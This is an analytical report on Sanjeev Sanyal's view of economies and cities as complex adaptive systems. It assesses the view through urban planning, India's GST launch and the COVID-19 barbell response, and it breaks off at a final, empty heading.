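# Sanjeev Sanyal on complex adaptive systems, economic policy and AI regulation

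## What Sanyal means by a complex adaptive system

Sanjeev Sanyal is an Indian economist, writer and government adviser. He spent more than two decades in financial markets, later as global strategist at Deutsche Bank, according to *Shri Sanjeev Sanyal*, a profile by the Economic Advisory Council to the Prime Minister (EAC-PM). The same profile says he became Principal Economic Adviser in the finance ministry in 2017 and moved to the EAC-PM in 2022. He was still one of the council's three full-time members in June 2026, according to Jha (2026), *PM reviews economic roadmap*. He has written on trade, cities, religion and history, and in 2024, with two co-authors, on regulating artificial intelligence.

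In most of this work, Sanyal holds that economies, cities and societies are complex adaptive systems (CAS), meaning that they have many interacting parts that adjust to one another, so the whole changes in ways nobody can predict from the parts. He argues that a government that accepts this should steer by watching results and adjusting, and should distrust detailed advance plans. He claims no credit for the concept. In *Note on non-attribution and other accusations*, Sanyal (2014) calls his definition a simplified version of the textbook one and points out that physicists, biologists and urban designers use the framework. His own contribution is the range of things he applies it to and the advice he draws from it.

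### Four features

*The Architecture of Hinduism* (Sanyal, 2014), an essay about religion, gives the fullest account of the concept. The website Bharata Bharati later reposted it in full. Most of its examples come from cities, languages and markets rather than Hinduism, and Sanyal contrasts each with Newtonian mechanics.

A complex adaptive system is more than the sum of its parts. A car is just its components assembled to a design, but no description of the Taj Mahal, however detailed, would define the city of Agra, and no grammar book defines English. Such descriptions also go out of date, because the system keeps changing even as people describe it.

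How such a system behaves also depends on its history, a property that Sanyal and the wider literature call path dependence. Two cities with the same population and roads may respond quite differently to the same new tax, because each has accumulated its own trades, habits and property claims. By contrast, identical footballs kicked in the same way follow the same path, whatever anyone did with them beforehand.

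Sanyal also makes the stronger claim that complex adaptive systems are irreversible. A mechanical system returns to its starting point if the forces on it are perfectly reversed. But he argues that running history backwards would turn English into some other language, not Old Saxon, and that a city that loses its industries becomes something like Detroit, half empty, or Venice, a museum, rather than a village again.

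Last, the system never settles into equilibrium, a state in which opposing pressures cancel out and nothing changes without an outside disturbance. Detroit kept shrinking even as house prices fell, although standard theory implies that lower prices should have drawn people back. Sanyal attributes this to increasing returns to scale, where growth makes further growth easier and decline likewise leads to further decline. He adds that share prices rise above any estimate of fair value and then fall well below it, spending little time in between.

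Most of the policy advice depends on this absence of equilibrium. Sanyal thinks a mayor or market regulator who tries to hold the system still will either fail or stifle it. In the essay, he discusses some activists who wanted laws against religious conversion to protect Hindu communities. He doubted that such laws would help, because they assume a stable level that can be defended, and a community already in a downward spiral needs expansion (new ideas, social work, alliances) more than legal protection. Still, he writes that markets, cities and even ecosystems can benefit from active management, provided the managers allow for constant movement.

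### The steam engine and the Frisbee

As Principal Economic Adviser, Sanyal drew the same contrast in a New Delhi talk that BusinessWorld quoted at length. He complained that socialist planners, Keynesians, monetarists and neoclassical economists all picture the economy as a gigantic machine, as shown by their vocabulary of equilibrium, liquidity, and fiscal and monetary levers. He had in mind a Victorian steam engine on fixed rails, with policymakers deciding how much coal to shovel in when it slows and how hard to brake when it speeds up. Designing a solution and implementing it meticulously is the right procedure for such a machine, but it makes less sense if the economy is closer to an ecosystem, reacting to technological, political and geopolitical shocks much as living things react to mutations.

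He illustrated this with a dog in a park. An eminent economist who wants the dog to catch a Frisbee measures the wind, researches the breed, studies the disc's design and feeds everything into a general equilibrium model, a set of equations that solves for the state in which all markets balance at once. The model forecasts where the Frisbee will land, and a Frisbee policy committee that meets every two months deliberates on the forecast. The economist then drags the dog to the predicted spot, ties it to a stake, walks back and throws. A gust of wind, a scratch on the disc or a slight error in the angle sends the Frisbee elsewhere, the dog misses it, and a new committee writes a long report, with charts, explaining why.

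Ordinary owners show the dog the rough direction and throw. The dog runs, looks up, corrects its course, looks again and jumps. Sanyal calls this a feedback loop, a cycle of observing the results of an action and using them to adjust the next one.

The second method works because early errors don't accumulate. A throw that is two degrees off line lands about a metre wide at thirty metres. The economist has to know about those two degrees in advance, along with the gust and the scratch, and any error in the estimate remains uncorrected until the disc lands. The dog doesn't need to know the causes because it sees their combined effect on the disc, and each new look replaces its last estimate.

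Andrew Haldane, then the Bank of England's executive director for financial stability, had already used the image in a paper called *The dog and the frisbee*, which he presented to central bankers at Jackson Hole on 31 August 2012. The Bank of England's *The dog and the frisbee* (2012), the notice that accompanied the paper, summarises it as an explanation of why complex financial regulation may be worse at controlling crises. Haldane was arguing for simple rules, whereas Sanyal uses the dog to argue for continual correction. The two often go together, but a regulator could easily have one without the other.

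### Where the idea came from

Sanyal set out the history of his thinking in November 2014, after commenters accused him of lifting the Hinduism essay from Rajiv Malhotra, a writer on Indian civilisation. He replied with a list of his own earlier work. The accusation gave him a strong motive to claim early dates for his ideas, but anyone can check the publications he listed.

The oldest work he relies on is a January 2007 working paper on Singapore, which he says clearly applies the framework. In the abstract of *Singapore*, Sanyal (2007) is less hostile to planning than in his later work. He argues that London and New York grew organically as clusters of talent, but that "intelligent planning" can encourage the same process in Asian latecomers. Two years earlier, Sanyal (2005), in *Singapore*, had used a mechanical term, asking how one might "engineer" a global city's dynamic. He seems to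 have drawn a sharper contrast between planning and adaptation later.

In *The Indian Renaissance*, a 2008 book on India's long decline and recovery, Sanyal compared legal systems. Under common law each judgment becomes a precedent, so the courts update the law case by case without anybody redesigning it. Civil-law countries rely more on codes, which a legislature has to amend. Sanyal also described Sanskrit as a language that fossilised, and blamed cultural and intellectual fossilisation for the decline of Kolkata, his birthplace.

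The 2014 essay on Hinduism describes a more elaborate design. Hindu scripture is divided into shruti and smriti texts. Shruti texts, chiefly the oldest Vedas, are canonical but general and open-ended. Smriti texts are specific, written by humans, and open to revision. Hindus can add new ones that contradict the old, or replace the much-criticised Manu Smriti altogether. Sanyal speculates that the ancient sages arranged it this way on purpose. That historical claim is conjecture, but the example shows clearly enough how to build an institution with a small fixed core and a large revisable remainder.

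Besides some recent columns on cities and slums, the list includes a Deutsche Bank report of October 2014, *The Age of Chinese Capital*, with a passage on what Sanyal called the economics of perpetual imbalance. He had made the argument a year earlier in a newspaper column, *The World Needs Deficits* (Sanyal 2013), which objected to economists who expect the world economy to behave as "a balanced mechanical arrangement", with trade surpluses and deficits evening out over time. He argued that in nearly every period of expansion, one region has run sustained deficits and another has financed them. His examples were Rome and India in the first two centuries, Spain in the sixteenth, and the United States and its creditors after 1944. He allowed one exception, the early nineteenth century, when the East India Company balanced trade by selling Indian opium in China. *The age of cheap capital*,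 his summary of the report for an Indian newspaper, concluded that economists should accept imbalances as "the natural state of being" and manage the distortions.

The history supports the theory less than Sanyal supposes, because a trade imbalance is not the same as a disequilibrium. Orthodox models can produce decades of surpluses and deficits with every market in equilibrium, simply because ageing countries save and younger ones borrow. Sanyal himself gives this kind of demographic explanation for the imbalances in his 2013 column. The Roman gold drain therefore refutes the idea that trade balances quickly, but it does little to weaken equilibrium theory.

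Sanyal's experience probably shaped his view of complex adaptive systems as much as theory did. In a Fortune India profile from his Deutsche Bank years, he said he had watched socialist planning damage Kolkata in the 1980s, which left him suspicious of rigid plans. When he later began reading about complex adaptive systems, the material "began to gel" with what he already thought. Gupta's later interview, *History books mainstream narratives are blatantly false*, quotes him as saying that his outlook had crystallised into a framework only over the preceding decade.

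Sanyal credits varied influences. The 2014 note names the urban theorist Jane Jacobs and the Austrian school of economists, and gives the Rig Veda as the ultimate inspiration. Sanyal (2023), in *India in the Age of Ideas*, a collection of essays first published in 2018, adds Friedrich Hayek, Karl Popper, Nassim Taleb, Joseph Schumpeter, Charles Darwin and Lee Kuan Yew, among others. Some of these influences are easy to trace. Hayek argued that no planner can assemble the knowledge scattered among millions of people, Jacobs defended untidy city streets against master planners, and Taleb writes about rare shocks that ruin the unprepared. Other connections are looser. For example, Sanyal told Fortune India that Heisenberg's uncertainty principle is part of CAS, but the principle limits how precisely one can know a particle's position and momentum together, and particles don't adapt.

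### Four working rules

This report summarizes the advice in Sanyal's writings as four rules. He did not number or word them this way.

1. **Do not rely on detailed forecasts.** In *India in the Age of Ideas* Sanyal calls the real world fundamentally unstable and unpredictable, and adds that a better forecasting model would not cure this.
2. **Set a few simple rules.** The model is Shruti: general principles that stay put while the detail changes. Common law, his other legal example, fits this rule badly, since it consists of a great mass of particular decisions.
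3. **Watch and revise.** Know what is happening now, respond quickly, and expect to respond again. A reviewer of the collection in Swarajya described the resulting manager as a tinkerer.
4. **Keep buffers against the worst.** In the Hinduism essay the buffer is internal diversity, which Sanyal compares to the genetic variety that lets a species survive an epidemic. In his government work it is a safety net for the poor.

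### Does "unpredictable" mean "do not forecast"?

The rest of Sanyal's argument depends on his rule about forecasts, and the people best placed to dispute that rule share his picture of the economy. Complexity economics grew out of a 1987 workshop at the Santa Fe Institute in New Mexico, where ten economists and ten natural scientists asked whether the world economy was an evolving complex system. In *Introduction*, Mealy, Bednar and colleagues describe a field that rejects equilibrium much as Sanyal does, and that has responded by building different models. Researchers in the field map the networks through which financial contagion spreads, find weak points in supply chains, and look for statistical regularities in firm size and wealth. Many use agent-based models, which simulate large numbers of households and firms, each following its own rules, so that economy-wide totals emerge from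 their behavior.

J. Doyne Farmer, who co-wrote that introduction, directs the complexity economics programme at an Oxford institute. Shah, in *A conversation with J. Doyne Farmer*, credits him with pioneering work on both chaos and the theory of prediction, which suggests that chaos does not rule out prediction. Farmer's publications include a 2022 paper with Anton Pichler and others on forecasting how pandemic shocks spread through an economy. The University of Chicago (2024), introducing an interview with him, describes a programme that uses large datasets to help forecast crashes and simulates policies before governments adopt them. It adds that Farmer once beat the Las Vegas casinos. Roulette is a good example to set beside the Frisbee. The wheel is highly chaotic, but a gambler who can time the ball only has to predict the next few seconds slightly better than chance.

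So the inference is too quick. Chaos rules out precise long-range forecasts, but not short-range forecasts, conditional forecasts or statements about probabilities. The Frisbee story discredits only the use of an equilibrium model to make a point forecast of the dog's position before the throw. The dog itself forecasts as it crosses the park, since it runs to where the disc is going.

Sanyal has conceded a good part of this. Deccan Herald's *What is barbell strategy* attributes to him the introduction to the Government of India's *Economic Survey 2021-2022*, the finance ministry's annual review. In it he quotes Hayek on "The Pretence of Knowledge" and criticises ever more elaborate forecasting models. But he also says planning is useful for analysing scenarios, identifying vulnerable groups and understanding the options, though not for predicting events deterministically. That position is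 sensible, and much closer to Farmer's than one would expect from the Frisbee story. Nobody can work out what a failed monsoon would do to food prices without some model, however rough, of how the two are connected. The remaining disagreement is over whether a government should commit in advance to a single forecast, and few complexity economists would want it to.

Sanyal's own forecasts also support this. In *Predictions of a Rogue Demographer* he challenged the United Nations' population projections and predicted that the world's population would peak at 8.5 billion in 2055 and fall to 8 billion by 2100. In the China report, he forecast that ageing would cut Chinese investment within five to ten years and flood the world with cheap capital. A Reuters columnist, in The Edge Markets' *Bretton Woods III or bust*, quoted his warning of "a long period of mediocre growth" if the United States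 failed to absorb that capital. Both predictions rest on demography, which changes slowly. Some parts of a complex system are evidently predictable enough to forecast, and a useful version of the rule would need to identify them.

Watching and adjusting works for the dog because it can run about as fast as the disc drifts, it gets many looks, and a miss does no harm. A power station takes years to build, so planners have to guess future demand for electricity before they can observe it. Trial and error is also riskier when a system cannot return to where it was, because a mistake may be permanent. Sanyal's answer is buffers, which help with mistakes that are survivable and that somebody notices in time.

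Sanyal names Popper as an influence. Popper held that a scientific theory must rule something out, so it is fair to ask what result would count against Sanyal's framework. The evidence in the Hinduism essay is mostly outcomes explained after the fact. In his account, London adapted and thrived, whereas Detroit, Birmingham and Kolkata did not adapt and declined, and the dinosaurs and the Soviet Union were inflexible and disappeared. Sanyal writes that flexibility "will always triumph over brute strength in the long run". No event can contradict this claim, because the long run has no date and flexibility has no measure apart from survival. In the New Delhi talk, he remarked that conceptual frameworks shape people's conclusions far more than observation does. He was talking about other economists, but the remark could also apply to his own framework.

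To test the theory properly, someone would need to score how adaptive a set of policies was before knowing the results, then compare how those policies performed with how committed plans performed on the same task. If the committed plans did as well under rapid change, Sanyal would be wrong about something important. The population forecast is easier to test than most of the theory, because it fails if the population passes 8.5 billion.

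Demonetisation is a harder case for him. In November 2016 the Indian government cancelled the 500- and 1,000-rupee notes overnight. They made up most of the country's cash by value, and the change was made nationally in one step, with no trial and no easy way to reverse it. Majumdar and Roychoudhury (2017), in *Meet Sanjeev Sanyal, an advisor extraordinaire*, report that over dinner with two journalists the following year, Sanyal called himself "a chaos theory guy" who opposed rigid planning, and then defended demonetisation as a "shock signal" to reset the system and show that the prime minister was in charge. He had joined the government only after demonetisation and, as a serving official, may not have been free to say anything else. But if the four rules allow a shock of that size, it is hard to think of a policy they exclude.

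## Cities and a national tax as examples of policy by feedback

In the New Delhi talk with the Frisbee story, Sanyal also gave two real examples. He compared the cities of Chandigarh and Singapore, and he discussed India's Goods and Services Tax (GST), which the government had launched shortly after he joined the finance ministry.

### Chandigarh and Singapore

Sanyal thinks Chandigarh and Singapore took opposite approaches to city design. He told the audience that the average Indian would probably name Chandigarh as a well-designed city, and that many would name Singapore as the best-designed city in the world. People therefore treat Chandigarh as a city that could become like Singapore with more effort.

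The Indian government conceived Chandigarh in March 1948 as a new capital for Punjab and, according to Seminar's *Chandigarh*, as an emblem of the country's future. Prime Minister Jawaharlal Nehru commissioned the architect Le Corbusier, who thought of buildings as "machines for living". Le Corbusier's master plan had broad, straight roads and a zone for each activity, and the city's managers have kept to the plan ever since.

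Singapore became independent in 1965 with slums, communal riots, no natural resources and too little water. In Sanyal's account, quoted in BusinessWorld, Lee Kuan Yew began with container shipping, using naval ports the British had abandoned, and cheap manufacturing, often of garments that copied well-known brands. By the 1970s wages and rents were too high for cheap manufacturing, so Singapore moved into electronics. By the late 1990s it was too expensive for electronics as well, so it moved into finance, then education and entertainment. Meanwhile, Sanyal says, Chandigarh remained "a subsidy scheme for civil servants". He credits what little buzz it has to Mohali, a suburb outside the city's plan, and points out that even its famous rock garden began as an illegal construction on forest land.

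He uses the comparison to argue that a government can carry out a good plan faithfully and still end up with a poor city. In *Liberalizing India's urban thinking*, Sanyal (2016) extends the point to economics. P. C. Mahalanobis, the planner behind India's early economic plans, saw the economy as a mechanical model of inputs and outputs, much as Le Corbusier saw the city. Sanyal thinks India began to drop this view of the economy in 1991 but never dropped it for cities. Even at its best, he writes, Chandigarh could only be another Canberra or Brasília, whereas Gurgaon, the boom town outside Delhi that grew by ignoring its official plans, could become another Singapore with better management.

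He has since become harsher. Business Today's *Chandigarh is the worst design* (2025) quotes him complaining that the city uses too much land to house too few people, and that India now treats the plan as heritage, so nobody can change it. The second complaint is the better one, because he could be right that people should be able to correct a city's design even if he is wrong about the merits of this one.

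### How much does Singapore plan?

Singapore's planning agency, the Urban Redevelopment Authority, credits today's city to six decades of long-term planning. Its long-term plans look at least 50 years ahead, and the first, in 1971, laid the groundwork for the expressways, the metro and Changi Airport. The agency reviews these plans every ten years, most recently in 2022.

Planners then translate the long-term plan into a Master Plan, a statutory document that sets the permitted use and density of each plot for the next 10 to 15 years. They have reviewed it every five years since 2003, according to the National Library Board (2009), with new versions in 2003, 2008, 2014 and 2019. The URA gazetted the latest on 1 December 2025. The library lists only two Master Plans before 2003, from 1958 and 1980, yet Singapore went from garments to electronics to finance in those years. Officials could amend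 the plan in between, but regular replacement began too late to explain the changes Sanyal admires, and industrial policy probably explains more of them.

The fate of the 1958 plan suits his argument better. According to the National Library Board, the government soon decided that the plan could not keep up with the pace of social and economic change, and asked the United Nations for help. Planners in Le Corbusier's tradition would have kept to the original plan. But Singapore still asked for another plan, in the form of a long-term framework.

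Singapore's planners now talk rather like Sanyal. Lim Eng Hwee, the URA's chief executive, writes in *Shaping Our City's Future* that the 2022 review projected land demand under several scenarios and set aside large tracts whose use the agency will decide closer to the time. At the Punggol Digital District, the state developer JTC can vary the mix of uses on each plot as long as the district total stays within its limit. The Centre for Liveable Cities' *Integrated Master Planning and Development* adds that planners choose "signposts" in advance, meaning changes that would prompt them to revisit a decision. Lim nevertheless concludes that planning "remains critical" for a small city-state.

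Singapore is an example of planning that officials regularly revise. Sanyal more or less concedes this in the 2016 essay. He denies that outstanding planning explains the city's success, but says that Singapore re-evaluates its whole economic and urban strategy every 15 years or so, an exercise he has taken part in. That is a very slow feedback loop, though planners have little choice with airports and power stations. They can build the airport and leave other land empty, which takes a good deal of foresight.

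The comparison is also weak because the two cities never had the same job or the same powers. Singapore is a sovereign state with its own taxes, trade policy and immigration rules. A law that took effect in 1960 gave its planners control over land development across the whole territory, and state agencies build its public housing and industrial parks. Sanyal says that each step up the value chain needed "radical urban surgery", which Chandigarh's managers could not have carried out. Nehru commissioned Chandigarh as an administrative capital, not a trading port, so a city of civil servants is roughly what he intended. Chandigarh should instead be compared with Canberra and Brasília, which Sanyal mentions as the best it could hope for. A fair test would be whether purpose-built capitals that loosened their plans did better than those that kept them.

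His comparison of two Formula One races is fairer, since both cities were attempting the same thing. Sanyal writes in *The ideology of cities* that in 2013 Delhi held its race on an expensive purpose-built track at the edge of the city, while Singapore ran its race through downtown streets, filling hotels and restaurants and putting its skyline on television for two days. In his account, Delhi had the better track but gained less. But the comparison is about seeing how the parts of a city affect one another, and Singapore could have worked out the benefits of a downtown race in advance, and presumably did.

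### Slums, and what draws people to cities

Sanyal's work on slums rests on closer observation. In an essay for LSE's *Governing Urban Futures*, he describes slums as "routers" for migrants, places where newcomers find a first room, a first job and news of better ones. Delhi's urban villages are his main evidence, and he divides their history into stages:

- A developer or the government buys the farmland around a village, but the villagers keep their houses, which are exempt from the usual building codes. They put up cheap rooms and rent them to construction workers.
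- After 10 to 15 years the building work dries up and the workers leave. Guards, maids and drivers replace them, bring their families, and create a market for English-medium schools.
- After another 10 to 15 years students, salesmen and small businessmen arrive, and the owners invest in their buildings to raise the rent.
- Finally the village gentrifies. Hauz Khas now has boutiques, galleries and a parking problem.

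Sikandarpur, in Gurgaon, moved from the second stage to the third within five years because a metro station opened nearby. Clear title also speeds up the change because it leads owners to invest. In Mumbai, where most slums stand on squatted land, residents may prosper, but the slums do not improve without outside help.

Sanyal wants the state to provide transport, sanitation and schools, and to encourage cheap rented rooms, starting with dormitories. He thinks slum-dwellers who are given title to their homes should be free to sell them. He objects to subsidised estates that leave no room for workshops and food stalls. In a column reproduced by Karmayog, he adds that redevelopment should happen in phases to avoid destroying the local economy, and that small towns should take some of the migrants.

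This is the most useful application of the framework so far, because Sanyal identifies a mechanism and predicts a difference between Delhi and Mumbai that a researcher could check. What happens to the people is less clear. Sanyal cites a UN-Habitat estimate that 60 million Indians moved out of slums between 2000 and 2010, and concedes that some may have gone home. UN-Habitat also defines slums by missing services and poor housing, so a family can leave the count by getting piped water, without moving or earning more. The village landlords plainly did well. The construction workers of the first stage move on to other sites, and Sanyal doesn't say how they fare.

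Sanyal, in *Cities in the Post-COVID Age*, asks why some cities recovered from the pandemic better than others. The urbanist Richard Florida had argued that a "creative class" of young, educated workers drives urban growth, which encouraged mayors to invest in lifestyle amenities. Sanyal argues that people move to Dubai for low taxes, to Texas for cheaper homes and to Singapore for the rule of law, and that amenities such as restaurants develop after they arrive. A mayor who agreed would deal with crime, housing costs and red tape before commissioning an arts quarter.

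Sanyal admits that the data are thin. Part of his case is a table comparing two sets of five-year growth forecasts by Oxford Economics, in which Istanbul falls from first to sixteenth among Europe's fastest-growing cities and Warsaw rises from fourth to first. Forecasts are odd evidence for him to use. The essay also seems inconsistent with his praise for the Singapore Grand Prix, which was meant to create buzz. He may have changed his mind in response to events, as he himself recommends.

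### The Goods and Services Tax

GST replaced most central and state taxes on goods and services on 1 July 2017. A business charges GST on its sales and deducts the GST it paid on its purchases. This deduction, called input tax credit, means each firm in a supply chain pays tax only on the value it adds. The GST Council, made up of central and state ministers, recommends the rates.

Many people wanted the government to wait. Sanyal told the New Delhi audience that it deliberately went ahead knowing that some systems weren't ready, because no model would have revealed the unintended consequences. He said it set up fast-moving groups to collect feedback and make adjustments.

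He was defending his employer's largest tax reform, but the GST Council's minutes for October 2017 support part of his account. They show that ministers had both data and complaints three months after the launch. The minutes list a group of ministers on computer problems, a committee on exports, figures for tax collected in August and September, and proposals to help small taxpayers.

They acted on the complaints quickly. On 6 October the Council let firms with an annual turnover of up to 15 million rupees file returns quarterly instead of monthly. Finance minister Arun Jaitley said these firms made up nearly 90% of all those registered, according to Scroll's *Businesses with turnover up to Rs 1.5 crore can now file returns*. The Council also raised the turnover limit for the composition scheme, under which small firms pay tax at a concessional rate, from 7.5 million rupees to 10 million,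 according to the Ministry of Finance's *Recommendations made by the GST Council in its 22nd Meeting* (2017).

Larger changes came on 10 November. The Ministry of Finance's *Recommendations made On GST Rate changes by the GST Council* (2017) lists 178 categories of goods, including shampoo, furniture, wristwatches and chocolate, that moved from the top rate of 28% to 18% five days later. Only 50 of the original 224 categories still had goods taxed at 28%.

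Udayavani's *Tax rate on 178 daily items reduced to 18% from 28%* (2017) reports that restaurants had been charging 12%, or 18% if they had air conditioning. The Council cut both rates to 5% but removed the input tax credit. Suppose an air-conditioned restaurant paid 60 rupees of GST on the supplies behind a 1,000-rupee meal. Before the change, it collected 180 rupees from the diner, deducted the 60 and sent the government 120. Afterwards, it collected 50, sent all of it to the government, and had to absorb the 60 or raise its prices. The new system was simpler to administer, but it broke the chain of credits that distinguishes GST from the taxes it replaced.

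The Council also gave up on invoice matching for the time being. The original design had the computer system compare each buyer's claim for credit with the seller's record of the same sale, so that nobody could claim credit for unpaid tax. TIOL's *GST Council revamps Composition Scheme* (2017) reports that at the November meeting the Council dropped two of the return forms used for matching and relied on a summary return instead.

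The Comptroller and Auditor General of India found in its *Executive Summary of Report No 11 of 2019* (2019) that GST had unified most of the old taxes and made input credit available along the whole supply chain. But two years after the launch, invoice matching was still missing, which left the system open to fraud. The auditor also blamed officials for not testing the system adequately before July 2017, according to The Wire's *Two Years On, GST System Still Has Many Glitches*.

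GST revenue was disappointing at first. Growth in the central government's indirect taxes fell from 21.33% in 2016-17 to 5.8% in 2017-18, according to Shankar IAS Parliament's *CAG report on GST*, a summary of the auditor's findings. The drop is weaker evidence of poor performance than it seems, because GST was in force for only nine months of 2017-18 and the Council cut rates halfway through that period.

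The auditor's next report, in March 2021, fits Sanyal's argument less well. Business Standard's *GST technical glitches behind input tax credit frauds* quotes the report's finding that the returns system was "still a work in progress" and that officials prolonged the uncertainty by repeatedly postponing the new forms. The auditor asked for a fixed timetable. Firms can adapt to a bad form more easily than to one that is always about to change, a drawback of continual adjustment that Sanyal's talk leaves out. The Council was still revising the rates in September 2025, when it abolished the 12% and 28% bands for most goods.

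### Who pays for the corrections

A faulty tax system takes up people's time and money. CRISIL's *Liquidity respite for exporters* (2017) counts 37 returns a year under the original rules, three a month and an annual one. Quarterly filing would have cut that to 13. A large company could give the work to its tax department, but a shopkeeper had to hire an accountant or spend evenings on it, and the burden was much the same however little the shop sold. The October relief applied only from that month onwards, so it did not compensate firms that had already paid for three months of monthly returns or had shut.

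Waiting would also have had a drawback, since it would have kept the old taxes in place longer. Sanyal is also right that some things are hard to learn before a launch. Nobody knew how much revenue GST would raise, so the Council may have deliberately set high rates and cut them once the money came in. Even so, the choice of starting rates determines who bears the risk, because shoppers overpay if rates are too high and governments lose revenue if they are too low.

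Officials could have found other faults with less trouble. A country can't easily pilot a tax on interstate trade in one state, but it can give the forms and the software to a few thousand volunteer firms and see where they get stuck. It can also start small firms on quarterly returns and tighten the rules later, rather than start with strict rules and loosen them.

Policy by feedback also depends on whose complaints policymakers act on. Small businesses and exporters took theirs to the Council and got results. The Hindu reported that tax experts saw the November cuts as a bold decision ahead of elections in Gujarat. Elections are also a feedback loop, but they make governments respond to organised voters in states that are about to vote, so a trader elsewhere with the same problem may wait longer.

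Sanyal's fourth rule is to keep buffers against the worst, and the government provided one for the states. The October minutes record compensation paid to them for July and August. State treasuries had protection from the first month in case the new tax raised too little, but small firms had to wait until October for theirs.

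## The barbell strategy in India's response to COVID-19

When COVID-19 reached India in early 2020, Sanyal was still Principal Economic Adviser, and he soon became one of the main public defenders of the government's response. He explained that response with an idea from finance, the barbell strategy.

### The barbell and Bayesian updating

An investor with a barbell strategy puts most of the money into very safe assets and the rest into very risky ones. Suppose someone with 100 rupees puts 90 into short-term government debt and 10 into speculative shares. If the shares become worthless, the investor loses about 10 rupees. If they triple, the investor ends up with about 120. The investor doesn't need to know how likely a crash is, because the split limits the loss. Someone who puts all 100 rupees into medium-risk shares needs to judge the risk correctly.

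Sanyal's version replaces the speculative shares with a series of policy steps, guided by Bayesian updating, which means revising the probability of a claim as new evidence arrives. Suppose officials think a new virus is equally likely to be severe or mild. A hospital study then produces a result that would occur 20% of the time if the virus were severe and 60% of the time if it were mild. In 100 such situations, officials would see that result 10 times with a severe virus and 30 times with a mild one, so the probability that the virus is severe falls from 50% to 10 in 40, or 25%. A second, independent study with the same result would lower it to 10%.

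Officials still have to decide what to do with that probability. If a severe epidemic would do ten times as much harm as a lockdown, and the lockdown would prevent all of it, then it is worth keeping until the probability of a severe epidemic falls below 10%. Sanyal gives no such probabilities or estimates of harm in his accounts of the pandemic, so "Bayesian" there means little more than paying attention to new information.

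### Sanyal's account

Sanyal wrote the lead article in *Post-Covid Economy* (2020), a special issue of Yojana, a government monthly that lets contributors give their own views. He wanted to record the reasons for decisions before anyone knew how they would turn out. In March 2020, he writes, officials knew little except that Wuhan had had a major outbreak and that many people were suddenly dying in northern Italy. The World Health Organization kept changing its position. Some experts advocated herd immunity, while one predicted 200 to 300 million infections in India by July and up to 2 million deaths.

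In Sanyal's account, the government hedged against the worst of these outcomes instead of choosing a forecast. It imposed a national lockdown on 25 March, when India had about 500 confirmed cases, and used the time to build up testing and quarantine. As information and medical capacity improved, it lifted the restrictions in steps and left more decisions to local governments. He says this strategy explains why the government locked down when there were few patients and reopened when there were many.

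The economic response followed the same order. In an early 2021 interview with Invest India, the government's investment agency, Sanyal said that the first measures were meant to cushion the poor and small firms, not to revive the economy. The lockdown had shut down supply as well as demand, so he saw no point in trying to stimulate the economy while it was in force. Once most of the economy was open, the government turned to infrastructure, which would leave the country with assets in return for its debt. By his figures, capital spending was 129% higher than a year earlier in October 2020, 249% higher in November and 62% higher in December.

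*Saving Lives and Livelihoods Amidst a Once-in-a-Century Crisis*, the first chapter of the Indian Ministry of Finance's 2020-21 Economic Survey, shows a less tidy pattern in the monthly figures. Capital spending rose by 57% in May, during the lockdown, and by 116% in June. It then fell in each of the next three months, as the economy was reopening. Monthly spending is erratic, and some of the autumn surge may have come from projects postponed from the summer.

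### Waterfall and Agile

A year later, Sanyal turned this account into a general theory of policy in the preface to the Government of India's Economic Survey for 2021-22. The Survey is a team effort and most of its chapters are unsigned, but Sanyal alone signed the preface, so it is the safest part to treat as his own view.

Sanyal contrasts two methods whose names are familiar to software developers. Under the Waterfall approach, officials analyse a problem in advance, draw up a detailed plan and follow it faithfully. He calls this the default in India and most of the world, and the basis of five-year plans and rigid urban master plans. Under the Agile approach, officials act in short steps and adjust each one to the results of the last. Conversable Economist's *Waterfall vs Agile* (2022) points out that India completed its last five-year plan in 2017, so by then Sanyal was arguing more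 against a way of thinking than against a planning system still in use.

The Survey's first chapter, *State of the Economy*, by India's Ministry of Finance, connects Agile to the barbell. Adjusting quickly helps a government respond to a shock but does not help it see the shock coming, so people need protection in the meantime. The chapter lists dozens of measures, of which the largest were:

- an extra 5 kg of free grain a month for each of 800 million people
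- 500 rupees a month for three months to about 206 million women with basic bank accounts
- guarantees on up to 4.5 trillion rupees of business loans, of which lenders had paid out 2.28 trillion by November 2021
- a one-year halt to new corporate insolvency cases, to stop one firm's default from bringing down others.

For the flexible leg, officials followed eighty high-frequency indicators, which show economic activity within days or weeks. These included electricity use, motorway tolls, digital payments and GST receipts. The ministry warns that each indicator gives only a partial view, that the data can be noisier than the national accounts, and that reading them is "as much an art as a science".

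The indicators also lacked data where it was most needed. Michael Patra, a deputy governor of the central bank, noted in Yojana that statisticians could not collect price quotations during the lockdown and had to fill in estimates. Officials gauged rural distress by tracking requests for work under the rural jobs scheme, but labourers stranded in cities could not make these requests.

### Output, infections and deaths

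According to *India, post-Covid-19*, output was 24.4% lower in April to June 2020 than a year earlier and 7.4% lower in the following quarter, before growth resumed at 0.5% and then 1.6%. Output fell by an estimated 7.3% over the whole of 2020-21, a figure the statistics office later revised to 5.8%. The economy had already been slowing, with growth falling from 8.3% in 2016-17 to 4% in 2019-20.

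India's Ministry of Finance estimated growth of 9.2% for 2021-22, which statisticians later raised to 9.7%. On the original estimates, private consumption was still about 3% lower than two years before, and output had recovered but was only 1.3% higher, so India had lost most of two years' growth.

The 2020-21 Survey makes much bigger claims about health. India's Ministry of Finance credits the government's strategy with preventing 3.7 million cases and saving more than 100,000 lives by the end of 2020. Using data from the 30 countries with the most confirmed cases, its economists estimated how cases vary with population, density, age and testing, and how deaths vary with cases, the share of elderly people and the number of hospital beds. Where India's recorded figures were lower than predicted, they credited policy with the difference. But the difference also includes the effects of everything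 else the model leaves out, and every death that officials failed to record is counted as a life saved.

The economists partly answered this by comparing Indian states. Those with stricter restrictions did better against their predicted figures, which cannot be due to anything common to the whole country, such as widespread BCG vaccination. This is better evidence, although states also differ in how well they record deaths. The economists also found that the stricter states' economies rebounded faster, but an economy that has fallen further has more room to rebound.

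The chapter also praises India for avoiding a second wave and says Argentina was the only other country to have done so. The ministry published it in January 2021. By May, daily cases had reached about four times their 2020 peak, and hospitals in several cities had run out of oxygen.

India officially counted just under half a million COVID-19 deaths in 2020 and 2021. The World Health Organization later estimated 4.7 million excess deaths (deaths above the number expected in normal times), and other researchers' estimates mostly fall between three and five million. The Indian government rejects the WHO's estimate. If these estimates are even roughly right, deaths did reach the 2 million in the forecast Sanyal quoted, but much later than predicted.

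India had no national lockdown during the second wave. States imposed their own restrictions, and the economic damage was much smaller even though the epidemic was far worse. This could mean the 2020 lockdown was stricter than necessary. But firms and officials also knew much more by 2021, which fits Sanyal's account of learning step by step.

### Did the barbell guide the decisions?

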